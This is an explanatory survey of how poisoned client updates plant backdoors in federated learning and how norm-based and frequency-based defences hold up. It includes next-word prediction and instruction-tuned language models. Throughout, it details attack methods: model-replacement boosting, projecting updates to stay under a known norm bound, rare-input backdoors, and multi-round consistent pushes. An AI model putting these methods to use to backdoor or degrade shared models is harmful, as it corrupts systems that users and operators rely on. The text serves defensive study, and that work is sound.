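# Norm-based and frequency-based defences against poisoned updates in federated learning: what they assume and when they fail

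## How a poisoned update enters a shared model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Phones, hospitals or banks, known as clients, each train a copy of the model on their own records, and a central server combines the results. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016. Its uses include next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021, *Back to the Drawing Board*).

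Federated learning protects privacy, but the server has to accept updates from machines it does not control, computed from data it never receives. A client can poison the model by sending an update designed to damage it or to plant hidden behaviour in it. Norm-based defences limit how large an update may be. Frequency-based defences break each update down into frequencies, much as an audio engineer does with a sound, and look for irregularities there.

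### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the procedure that most systems still follow, federated averaging. At round *t* the server holds a global model, which is a long list of parameters *w*<sub>t</sub>. Then:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them *w*<sub>t</sub>.
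2. Each chosen client *k* trains the model on its own *n*<sub>k</sub> examples, usually making several passes over them.
3. The client subtracts *w*<sub>t</sub> from its locally trained model and sends back the difference, Δ<sub>k</sub>. This difference is its update.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the global model.

In symbols, with S for the set of chosen clients:

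$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \, \frac{\sum_{k \in S} n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S} n_k}$$

Here η is the server's learning rate, which sets how much the model changes each round. When η = 1, the formula is equivalent to averaging the clients' models. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) estimate that a realistic phone deployment has at least ten million clients, of which the server picks perhaps 100 to 1,000 per round.

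In each round, federated averaging starts every chosen client from the same parameters, *w*<sub>t</sub>, so each update is a change from a common point and the server can sensibly compare updates with one another. Sharing a starting point also helps averaging work. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the result performed badly, but when the two had started from the same parameters, the average performed better than either network.

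An update can have far fewer entries than the model has weights. Recent studies that fine-tune language models often use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave each large weight matrix fixed and add to it the product of two much thinner trainable matrices. The client trains and sends only the thin matrices.

### Length and direction

An update is a vector, so it has a length and a direction. Real updates have millions of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an honest client sends a = (3, 4). Its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is √(9 + 16) = 5. The cosine distance between a and another update b depends only on the angle between them:

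$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

| Update b | Norm | Cosine distance from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10 | 0 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 1 |
| (−3, −4) | 5 | 2 |

The first update is twice as long as the honest one and points the same way. The last points in the opposite direction, but a check on length alone would accept it.

Now suppose nine honest clients with equal amounts of data each send (3, 4), while one attacker sends (−3, −4). The average is (2.4, 3.2), so the model still moves in the right direction, but a fifth less far. If the attacker multiplies the update by ten, to (−30, −40), the average becomes (−0.3, −0.4) and the model moves backwards. This multiplication is called boosting. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) notes that a single malicious client can destroy a model that the server trains by plain averaging,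 and boosting explains why. Boosting also makes the update detectable, since its norm is 50 while the others have a norm of 5.

### Kinds of poisoning

An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs and leaves its ordinary behaviour unchanged. Sun and colleagues give the examples of an image classifier that labels some green cars as birds but recognises other cars correctly, and a text model that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". The trigger can be a natural property of the input, as in these examples, or a mark the attacker adds, such as a small letter in a picture.

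Sun and colleagues say backdoors are harder to notice than untargeted attacks because overall accuracy stays high. Shejwalkar and colleagues answer that a mild untargeted attack can also go unnoticed for a long time. If poisoning holds a handwriting model at 78–82% accuracy, its owner has no way of knowing that it could have reached 85%.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the client trains as usual on a dataset that contains mislabelled or doctored examples. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the client's software and alters the update directly. Model poisoning gives the attacker more power. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that some functions inside a network, such as taking the larger of two numbers, have a gradient of 0 or 1 whatever the data, but an attacker who writes the update by hand can enter any number there. This freedom also helps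 the attacker disguise the update. According to *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), malicious updates can have plausible entries, directions and distances from the honest updates and still degrade the model.

Some poisoned data loses its effect when updates are averaged, but backdoor triggers survive better. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites work in which aggregation diluted wrongly labelled data so much that the attack became largely ineffective. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defences with every client taking part in every round. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, flipped labels achieved the attacker's aim on 9.1% of test inputs, averaged over the defences. A trigger planted in the training data did so on 74.2%, although the attacker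 did not alter any updates directly.

### What the server can inspect

In the basic scheme, the server receives every update in full and can identify which client sent it. It can measure the update, compare it with the others and discard it. It has no access to the clients' data or training, so it cannot check whether an update came from training.

Updates can leak private information. McMahan and colleagues point out that for a simple model based on word counts, the non-zero entries of a gradient can reveal exactly which words a user typed. Secure aggregation closes this leak. In a common version, clients add random masks to their updates, and the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together, so the server learns only the sum ΣΔ<sub>k</sub>. But *CQSA* (2026) notes that a server that cannot see individual updates is less able to detect malicious ones, and *Keyed Provenance Watermarking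 with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that secure aggregation provides only confidentiality.

A server can still enforce a limit on the norm of each update when secure aggregation hides the individual updates. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a system that does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true. Each client proves that the norm of its hidden update lies within a set bound, and the server obtains the sum after three rounds of communication. Malicious clients can still send any vector within the bound. Defences that compare clients' updates are harder to combine with secure aggregation, because they need the individual vectors it hides.

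Many servers could inspect individual updates but don't. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, surveyed the available software and found that more than half of the industrial platforms lack secure aggregation. Seven of the nine platforms they list also offer no guarantee against poisoning.

Even when the server can see every update, it faces a harder problem because honest clients' updates differ from one another. One person's phone holds that person's messages and photographs, which do not represent the whole population. Such data is non-IID, meaning that the clients' datasets follow different distributions. Researchers usually simulate it by dividing the classes unevenly, so that one client gets mostly cats and another mostly trucks. Honest updates then differ in length and direction. Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023) observe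 in *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* that this makes it difficult to tell differences caused by the data from those caused by an attack.

In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, five of the defences kept average accuracy at roughly 80% or higher against model poisoning when all clients had similar data. On non-IID data only FLTrust did, and the next best defences, including norm clipping, kept it at about 66%. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from its own small clean dataset, which not every server has.

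### Who the attacker is

Most defences assume that malicious clients are a minority, because a server with no independent standard for a good update can only compare each update with the majority. Zhang and colleagues tabulate the condition for each method, and most require 2*f* + 1 < *n*, where *f* is the number of malicious clients and *n* is the total number of clients.

Researchers disagree about what share of clients an attacker is likely to control. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier studies of untargeted attacks assumed the attacker controlled 20–50% of clients. For an app with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. They proposed assuming at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, and concluded that plain averaging is "highly robust" at those levels. In their own results, however, accuracy on a handwriting task fell from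 83.4% to 73.4% when 0.01% of clients poisoned the model.

Mozaffari and colleagues later tied the share of malicious clients to the type of system. Taking over real devices is expensive, so less than 1% is plausible for a well-guarded app, while a platform that lets anyone register may face more than 10% fake clients. Chen and colleagues use 1–10% and add that the server picks clients at random, so an attacker can't count on having clients in a given round. In their example, where the server picks 10 of 100 clients each round, an attacker would need to control 71 to be 99% sure of having at least four picked. When they tested backdoors with random selection and with clients and devices that differed from one another, several attacks were much weaker on tabular data, though a number still worked well on images and text.

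Attackers also differ in what they know. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and shapes updates to pass it. *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) allows for an attacker who knows the server's aggregation rule perfectly and trains the poisoned model to keep its norms and cosine distances within the range that honest training produces. Sun and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker knows the server's limit on the norm of an update. Tests against adaptive attackers matter most, because stopping only attackers who ignore the defence is weak evidence that it works.

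### Scoring a defence

Backdoor attacks are evaluated with two metrics. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Attack success rate (called backdoor accuracy in some papers) is the share of trigger inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Evaluating a defence requires both, because a server could block every backdoor by rejecting all updates, but the model would then learn nothing. Untargeted attacks have no trigger, so only main-task accuracy applies.

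Zhang and colleagues score defences against attacks through the training data by dividing accuracy under attack by accuracy without an attack, then adding one minus the attack success rate. A defence that stops the attack completely with no loss of accuracy scores 2. The best defence they tested scored about 1.8 when clients had similar data and about 1.6 when clients' data differed.

Many studies report the attack success rate only after the final round, but Chen and colleagues show that it can swing widely from one round to the next. They average it over the last tenth of training and report the spread. They also describe an attack on shopping records that reached a high success rate at one particular share of malicious clients, but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at that same share, which would make the backdoor hard to hide.

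### Two assumptions about harmful updates

Defences that limit the length of updates assume that a harmful update must be unusually long. Shejwalkar and colleagues call this the intuition behind norm bounding. The ten-client example above fits this assumption, because the attacker was outnumbered nine to one and had to boost the update to reverse the average. But that attacker was trying to reverse the whole of training in a single round. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour on only a few inputs, and the attacker may have many rounds to introduce it.

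Frequency-based defences assume that a harmful update must look unusual in some frequency band. They apply a transform, commonly the discrete cosine transform, to rewrite the update's list of numbers as a sum of slow and fast waves. Fereidooni and colleagues propose that poisoned updates differ from honest ones in the slow waves. They argue that a backdoor forces the model to learn an artificial link between trigger and output, which leaves extra structure in the weights, and that this structure shifts energy from some frequencies to others. *ProtegoFed* (2026) extends the idea to language models that several organisations tune together, using the frequencies of gradients to find poisoned training examples.

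The averaging formula adds up whatever the clients send, so it does not guarantee that a poisoned update will have an unusual length or an unusual spectrum. An update with an ordinary length and spectrum would pass both norm-based and frequency-based checks, and only experiments can show whether it could still do harm.

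## How limiting the length of updates stops boosted attacks

Averaging weakens every update. With 30 clients in a round, each supplies a thirtieth of the change to the model. An attacker who trains a backdoor into a local copy and sends the update unchanged will lose most of the backdoor in the average. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) used this kind of data poisoning as its baseline, and it failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. An attacker with only one round therefore has to send a much longer update, which a limit on norms catches.

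### Why a lone attacker has to boost

Suppose *n* clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, and the server learning rate is 1. Client 1 is the attacker, who has trained a backdoored model *v* and wants the next global model to equal *v*. Splitting the average into the attacker's part and everyone else's gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\Delta_1 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=2}^{n}\Delta_k$$

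Late in training, honest updates tend to cancel one another, so the last term is close to zero. Setting the new model equal to *v* and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_1 \approx n\,(v - w_t)$$

An ordinary client would send *v* − *w*<sub>t</sub>. The attacker sends *n* times this difference, and the server's averaging divides it by *n*. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. For a server learning rate η, the factor becomes *n*/η. Several attackers in the same round can split the boost between them, as *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* (2025) notes, so that each sends a shorter update.

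The derivation depends on the honest updates cancelling out. Early in training they don't, because all the clients are still training the model on the same basic patterns, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the first rounds quickly disappeared.

"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" tested the attack on CIFAR-10 photographs and on next-word prediction with posts from 83,293 Reddit users, with no limit on the norm of the attacker's update. The boost factor was 100 in both tasks, because the paper's formula divides by the total number of clients, not just the number the server picked. One boosted update immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% and left main-task accuracy unchanged. The backdoor then faded gradually as honest clients kept training.

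A smaller boost can also work, but how well depends on the task. In the word-prediction experiment, factors below 100 still gave a high attack success rate. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) reports weaker results for small boosts in an experiment with ten clients and a backdoor that made the model classify the digit 4 as a 7. Factors below ten planted the backdoor, but it became strong only at ten or more.

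The length of the update also depends on the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues boosted updates by a factor of 80 and measured the norm needed to make the model finish the phrase "pasta from Astoria is" with a chosen word. The norm was 37.3 for "amazing", a common word, 53.3 for "delicious", and 89.5 for "palatable", a rare word. An attacker who is free to choose the backdoor can therefore pick one that needs a shorter update.

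### What thresholding and clipping do to a boosted update

Suppose a round has 30 clients and the backdoored model is at distance 3 from the current global model. To replace the global model, the attacker must send an update of norm 30 × 3 = 90. If the server limits the norm of every update to *M* = 3, it shrinks the attacker's update from 90 to 3. After the usual division by 30, the model moves 0.1 towards the backdoor instead of 3.

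The server can apply the limit in two ways. Under norm thresholding, it drops every update whose norm exceeds *M* and averages the rest. Under clipping, it replaces each update with

$$\text{clip}(\Delta_k) = \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\; \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M\right)}$$

and averages the results. An update no longer than *M* stays as it is, because the denominator is then 1. (The formula in the paper by Sun and colleagues adds up the clipped updates without dividing by the number of clients, which looks like a slip.)

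Clipping and thresholding have different effects on an attacker who ignores the length limit. In the earlier example, nine honest clients each sent (3, 4) and the attacker boosted (−3, −4) to (−30, −40), which made the model move backwards. With *M* = 5, clipping shrinks the attacker's update back to (−3, −4), so the average is (2.4, 3.2), the same as without boosting. Thresholding removes the attacker's update, so the average is (3, 4).

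Thresholding and clipping work equally well against an attacker who knows *M*, because the attacker sends an update of norm *M* or less, which both rules let through unchanged. Sun and colleagues assume the attacker knows *M* and so treat the two rules as one defence. The choice still matters to honest clients, because clipping halves an honest update of norm 2*M*, whereas thresholding discards it.

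The example generalises. If *f* attackers take part in a round, the combined length of their contributions cannot exceed the sum of the separate lengths, so

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{attackers}} \Delta_k \right\rVert \;\le\; \frac{fM}{n}$$

The attackers reach this limit when they all send the same vector of norm *M*. The server learning rate multiplies the limit. If the server weights clients by the amount of data they hold, the attackers' share of the total weight replaces *f*/*n*. A server that accepts clients' reported data sizes without checking them therefore lets attackers raise the limit by overstating how much data they have. With thresholding, if *M* is so low that the server also drops honest updates, *n* shrinks to the number of updates that remain, and each attacker who stays within *M* gains influence.

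Whether *fM*/*n* is small depends on what the honest clients contribute. Suppose that 29 honest updates have norm 2 and point at right angles to one another. Together they move the model by about 0.36, so an attacker who moves it by 0.1 has a substantial effect. The limit also applies only to an update's length, so the attacker can move the model by 0.1 in any direction, and can do so again in every round they join.

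### The test on handwritten digits

Most later work on norm bounds refers to one experiment by Sun and colleagues. They used the digits in EMNIST, a handwriting dataset with about 100 images from each of 3,383 people, and treated each person as a client. In every round, the server picked 30 clients, and each trained a small image-recognition network for five passes over its own data.

The backdoor made the model read 7s written by certain people as 1s, but did not have to affect anyone else's 7s. In earlier experiments, only the attacker had the targeted examples. Sun and colleagues let honest clients have correctly labelled ones, so ordinary training could undo some of the damage.

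The attackers knew the norm bound *M* and kept their updates within it even after boosting. With 30 clients, this limited the norm of an update before boosting to only 0.1 for a bound of 3, 0.17 for a bound of 5 and 0.33 for a bound of 10. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates had norms below 2, so all three bounds barely affected honest clients.

| Bound *M* | Furthest one attacker among 30 clients can move the model per round | Result with one attacker in every round |
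|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | Stopped the backdoor, with almost no effect on main-task accuracy |
| 5 | 0.17 | Did not stop the backdoor |
| 10 | 0.33 | Did not stop the backdoor |

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) reports that a bound of 3 cut the attack success rate from 89% to 5%. The margin was thin, however, because the defence stopped working somewhere between a bound of 3, which is 1.5 times the norm that most honest updates stayed under, and a bound of 5, which is 2.5 times that norm.

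Sun and colleagues also compared having one attacker in every round (3.3% of clients) with having one in every ten rounds (0.33%). The backdoor became less effective once the share of attackers dropped below 1%, both with a norm bound of 10 and without a bound. It made little difference whether attackers appeared on a fixed schedule or were selected at random. The attack also became harder as the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50, partly because honest clients then held more examples that contradicted it.

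Sun and colleagues tested one fairly easy task and didn't claim to have found the best attack. They pointed out that an attacker might skip boosting and directly design the most harmful update within the length limit, or plan across several rounds.

### Adding noise, and harder tests

With the bound of 5, Sun and colleagues also had the server add a little Gaussian noise to every coordinate after clipping each update. The noise weakened the backdoor further without hurting the main task much. It's not clear how much noise they used, because the text gives 0.025 as the variance, while the graph gives it as the standard deviation. The noise would typically be about six times larger if 0.025 is the variance.

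Clipping updates and adding noise is a method from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the result of a computation would be nearly the same with or without any one person's data. Clipping limits how much one client can change the model, and noise hides the change that remains. This may also explain the method's effect on backdoors, since an attacker's clipped update changes the model so little that modest noise can obscure it.

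Sun and colleagues added too little noise for real privacy, and researchers call their version weak differential privacy. Naseri and colleagues explain that it falls short because it does not account for the total leak over all rounds. Differential privacy measures the possible leak with a number, ε. If that number is ε for each round, the total after *r* rounds is *r*ε.

Naseri and colleagues then repeated the digit experiment with 2,400 clients, of whom the server picked 1% per round, including one attacker. The attack succeeded 88% of the time with no defence and 37% with norm bounding alone, compared with 5% under norm bounding in the original study. Weak differential privacy reduced the success rate to 16%. Full differential privacy, in which the server clips updates and adds enough noise to keep ε at 3, reduced it to 6%, with a limited loss of main-task accuracy.

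Another experiment used local differential privacy, in which each client adds noise during its own training. The attack success rate fell to 10%, but only because the attacker added noise as well. When only the honest clients added it, the defence could make the backdoor stronger.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested three stronger attacks, in which the attacker knew the bound and stayed within it. One task was again to make the model label 7s as 1s, and another was to make a CIFAR-10 model label green cars as birds. Without a bound, one attacker could plant either backdoor in a single round by boosting its update 30-fold for the digits or 100-fold for the cars. A bound of 4 for the digits and 5 for the cars stopped all three attacks. When the attacker took part in every round, bounds of 1 and 5 still worked and barely reduced main-task accuracy, but bounds of 10 and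 30 were too loose.

In these experiments, the attackers' influence grew with their number, as *fM*/*n* implies. On the digits, the attack success rate stayed near zero when attackers made up at most 6.6% of the clients in a round, and exceeded 50% when they made up 26.7%. On the photographs, it was low when attackers made up at most 5% of the clients and exceeded 50% when they made up half.

Lycklama and colleagues also compared attackers who control a client's software with weaker ones who can only mislabel its training data. Under a norm bound, the weaker attackers achieved at least 60% of the stronger ones' success rate. A bound therefore removes much of the advantage of controlling the software. It doesn't stop a client from planting backdoors by training normally on mislabelled data, and backdoors on rare inputs still worked when the attacker took part repeatedly, round after round.

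### Enforcing a bound on updates the server cannot see

Norm bounds need little computation because the server calculates only one length per update. The work grows in proportion to the size of the model, as it does for averaging. Multi-Krum, a defence that compares every update with every other, needs work proportional to the square of the number of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this too much computation for production systems, where a round can include up to 5,000 clients.

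The check also needs only one update at a time, which is why clients can prove that they respect the bound even under secure aggregation. *RoFL* is a working system built on this idea. The client first sends a commitment to every entry of its update. A commitment is like a sealed envelope: the server can't read the number inside, and the client can't change it later. Unlike real envelopes, commitments can also be added together, so the server can combine those of all clients and recover only the total. The client then supplies three proofs:

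1. It commits to the square of every entry and proves that each square matches its entry.
2. It proves that the squares add up to less than *M*².
3. It proves that every single entry lies within a limited range.

The last proof, the range proof, is needed because the cryptography uses clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round to zero after a very large value. In ordinary arithmetic, a sum of squares below *M*² would already rule out large entries. But if numbers wrap at 100, an entry of 10 has a square of 100, which counts as 0. Without the range proof, a malicious client could use such entries to get an enormous update past the length check.

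These proofs require a lot of computation and bandwidth. For a model with 262,000 parameters, Lycklama and colleagues measured 157 seconds of computation per client per round on a strong machine and 514 on a weak one. Each client uploaded 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without cryptography. For a similar-sized image model, they estimated a full training run would take 106 times as long as with secure aggregation alone. Compressing the updates reduced this to about ten times, but accuracy dropped from 85% to 82%.

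Later systems are more efficient and close some gaps. Ma and colleagues point out that a *RoFL* server must abandon the whole round when it detects a cheating client. Their system, *Armadillo*, excludes that client and still delivers the sum. On a single thread of an Apple M4 processor, a client with an update of roughly 16,000 entries needs about 2 seconds to prove the norm bound, another 6 to prove the range of the entries, and 7 to prove that it followed the aggregation procedure. Ma and colleagues designed *Armadillo* for small models and put large language models out of scope. Low-rank adapters make a language model's update much smaller, but it usually still has more than 16,000 entries.

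In *SLVR* (2025), several parties jointly compute the norms without seeing the updates, and they also test each client's model on validation data from other clients. *TAPAS* (2026) uses two servers and proves an exact limit on the largest entry of an update. It also checks that both servers hold consistent views of each client's secret, so a client cannot tell them different things. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the client commits separately to the original norm and to the update rescaled to length 1. The client then proves that the rescaled update has a length close to 1, with a small tolerance because rounding makes exact equality impossible.

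### Whether a simple bound is enough in practice

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that a norm bound is enough for large deployments. The limit *fM*/*n* helps explain why. When the server picks clients at random, *f*/*n* is on average the share of all clients that the attacker controls. They put this share at 0.01% for attackers who alter updates directly, so the average push is at most *M*/10,000 per round. In most rounds, the server picks none of the attacker's clients.

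Their experiments used untargeted attacks in which the attackers knew the bound and sent updates of exactly that norm. With up to 1% of clients compromised, norm bounding kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point on all three datasets, and the more sophisticated defences did no better. In a longer test with 0.1% of clients compromised, norm bounding had lost up to five points after 5,000 rounds, while Multi-Krum and trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each entry, had lost nothing.

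Shejwalkar and colleagues also explain why an attacker is unlikely to control a larger share of clients in a well-guarded app. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each or rent a network of hacked ones, keep them hidden from security software, and pay engineers to follow every change in the app. Anyone able to do this could probably make more money from bank fraud. An insider might control 10% or more of clients, but could probably control the server as well.

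The argument is persuasive for the case it covers, untargeted poisoning of a well-guarded system with very many clients. Lycklama and colleagues extended part of it to backdoors. They agree that an attacker can easily get picked once, which is enough for a boosted attack, and that a norm bound stops that attack. The attacker would need to control more than 1% of clients to be picked round after round, which means hundreds of thousands of devices in a large deployment.

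Later work has mostly challenged the assumption that an attacker controls few clients. Mozaffari and colleagues describe fake clients, which are easy to create in large numbers because one computer can emulate many devices. The reassuring figures for Google's keyboard therefore don't apply to a platform that lets anyone register.

Attacks have also improved. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, broke eight defences with untargeted updates that reinforce one another across rounds, and concluded that federated learning is "considerably less robust than previously thought". Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, studied backdoor attackers who know the defence, its settings and all the honest updates in each round. These attackers broke 13 defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and needed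 only one malicious client to break some of them.

Fenaux and colleagues attribute these failures partly to a weakness in every defence that rejects outliers or limits each update's influence, including norm bounding. Such a defence must accept some updates for the model to learn, so it will also accept a poisoned update that is close enough to the honest ones. But their result does not contradict that of Shejwalkar and colleagues. One client in 20 is 5%, or 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, and a real attacker is unlikely to see every honest update in advance. A group of hospitals might have only 20 clients, but a phone app is likely to have far more.

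*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) raises a more awkward challenge. It studies language models that several parties train together to follow instructions, and argues that the practical danger may come from untrusted data spread among many honest clients, even if no client is malicious. Those clients would train normally and send updates of ordinary length. Keeping attackers out would not help, because *f* would then count every client that holds some of the poisoned data.

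## Attacks that stay short and add up over many rounds

A norm bound limits how far an attacker can move the model in one round, but training lasts for hundreds or thousands of rounds. In the earlier example, with 30 clients and a bound of *M* = 3, one attacker can move the model by 0.1 per round. By pushing in the same direction for 100 rounds, the attacker can move it by 10, which is more than the distance of 3 to the backdoored model, with updates that all pass the length check.

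### When small pushes add up

The total depends on whether the pushes point the same way. If *p*<sub>t</sub> is the attacker's contribution to the global model in round *t*, the squared length of the total is

$$\left\lVert \sum_t p_t \right\rVert^2 = \sum_t \lVert p_t \rVert^2 + 2\sum_{s<t} p_s \cdot p_t$$

When all 100 pushes are identical, the products in the last term are as large as they can be, and the total length is 100 × 0.1 = 10. When the directions are random, those products are close to zero in a model with many parameters, and the total length is about √100 × 0.1 = 1. Over *T* rounds, an attacker who always pushes in the same direction moves the model about √*T* times as far as one who pushes in random directions.

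Both totals assume that honest clients do not push back. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the attacker has moved the model by a distance *D*, and honest training removes a fraction *c* of that distance in each round:

$$D_{t+1} = (1-c)\,D_t + \frac{fM}{n}$$

The distance then levels off at *fM*/(*cn*). With a push of 0.1 per round and *c* = 10%, it never exceeds 1. With *c* = 1%, it passes 6 after 100 rounds and approaches 10. The fraction *c* also determines how quickly the damage fades after the attacker leaves. Fifty rounds later, less than 1% of the distance remains if *c* = 10%, but 60% remains if *c* = 1%.

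In real training, *c* varies from one change to another. Honest clients quickly correct a change that makes the model worse on their own data, but they barely correct one that doesn't affect that data. A backdoor therefore lasts longer if it uses inputs that honest clients rarely have.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with "edge-case backdoors". These target natural inputs that the model would normally classify correctly but that are very unlikely to appear in its training or test data. The attacker does not need to add a mark to the input. One backdoor made a CIFAR-10 model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Another made a digit model read 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s, and a third made a model label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

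To stay within a norm bound, the attacker can project its model onto a norm ball, the set of models within a distance δ of the current global model *w*. If a training step takes the attacker's model *v* outside the ball, projection moves it to the nearest point in the ball, *w* + δ(*v* − *w*)/‖*v* − *w*‖, and training continues from there. Clipping uses the same arithmetic, but the server applies it to a finished update, which may weaken a backdoor that needed the full length. An attacker who projects during training can keep searching for the strongest backdoor that fits inside the ball.

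Wang and colleagues compared three attackers. The first could only change the training data, the second trained with projection, and the third also boosted its update but kept the boosted update within the limit. The main tests used CIFAR-10 with 200 clients and tweets with 1,948 clients. The server picked ten clients per round, and one attacker took part in every tenth round, so 1% of updates were malicious.

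Projected training with a carefully chosen limit got past norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and RFA uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Krum sometimes helped the attacker, because it could select the poisoned update and discard all the honest ones.

The attacker who could only change the data got past norm clipping and RFA by planting the backdoor a little at a time. On CIFAR-10, Krum and Multi-Krum rejected these updates because they were too far from the others, but on tweets only Krum rejected them.

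The results also depended on who else held the rare inputs. When the attacker held half of them and about 2% of honest clients held the rest, with correct labels, the backdoor weakened but remained fairly strong. It weakened further when the attacker held only 10% and about 5% of honest clients held the rest. The simple model predicts this, since more honest examples mean a larger *c*.

Lycklama and colleagues later compared rare and common targets under the same kind of norm bound, with one attacker in every round. The attack success rate on common inputs stayed below 10% throughout training. On rare inputs, it reached 50% after 75 rounds for digits and 500 rounds for photographs. The bound for digits was between 0.24 and 0.86, and each round had 30 clients. With a server learning rate of 1, the attacker could therefore have moved the model a total distance of at most about 2 in those 75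 rounds.

This helps explain why a bound of 3 was enough for Sun and colleagues, whose honest clients also held examples of the targeted digits.

An attacker can also make a common input rare by adding a mark, or trigger, to it. When Lycklama and colleagues added an artificial trigger to the common targets, the attack success rate rose by more than 85% on digits and 25% on photographs. A norm bound that protects common inputs therefore doesn't protect against backdoors with triggers.

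Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why short backdoors can exist. Suppose an attacker can make a fully connected network misclassify *m* chosen inputs by altering each one by less than ε. They prove that changing the weights of a single layer can then produce the same errors on the unaltered inputs, while leaving the model's answers on ordinary data unchanged. The size of the change is at most

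$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

Here ρ is larger when the layer responds more distinctly to different examples. The theorem also gives a lower limit, which rises when the targeted inputs resemble ordinary ones, again favouring rare targets. But the proof requires the layer's responses to all the examples to be linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more examples than neurons in the layer. Most real training sets have far more examples than that, so the theorem makes short backdoors plausible but doesn't guarantee them.

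Filtering out unusual updates can also exclude honest clients whose data is unusual. When Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled Southwest planes to ten honest clients, Krum never accepted any of their updates. Adding enough noise to the global model weakened the backdoor but also reduced accuracy, and the model's ability to recognise Southwest planes correctly fell more than its ability to recognise other aircraft.

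### Untargeted attacks that keep one direction

An untargeted attack is harder to sustain because it damages the model on the honest clients' own data, so their updates correct the damage in every round. The attacker must outweigh these corrections, which makes it more important to keep the malicious updates consistent from round to round.

Researchers were already working on attacks that build up over time in 2020. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proposed centred clipping, in which the server limits how far each update may lie from a reference point *v*, such as the previous round's result:

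$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (\Delta_k - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k - v \rVert}\right)$$

The limit τ applies to the difference between an update and *v*, so an update cannot depart much from recent history. Clients also send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, which reduces random variation and makes a persistent attacker easier to outweigh.

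*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) pointed out that momentum can also help the attacker. Because momentum makes the reference point change slowly, an attacker who always pushes at right angles to the reference pushes in similar directions from one round to the next, and the effects accumulate.

Most untargeted attacks still undid much of their own effect by changing direction between rounds. Xie and colleagues counted how often a malicious client reversed its push on a parameter from one round to the next, in a digit-recognition task where the server used trimmed mean. Choosing directions at random would reverse the push on 50% of parameters each round. The Fang attack, which pushes against the honest updates, reversed it on about 10% per round during the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error rate was high. In the last 1,500 or so rounds, it did so on more than 40%, and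 the model recovered. The MPAF attack reversed its push on more than 35% throughout.

In the PoisonedFL attack, the attacker chooses at random whether to push each parameter up or down and keeps that choice throughout training. The aim is to move the model so far in this arbitrary direction that its predictions are no better than guesses. The attacker needs neither training data nor knowledge of the defence. The attacker bases the size of the updates on recent changes in the global model, and reduces it if the model does not seem to be moving in the chosen direction, which suggests that a filter is rejecting the updates.

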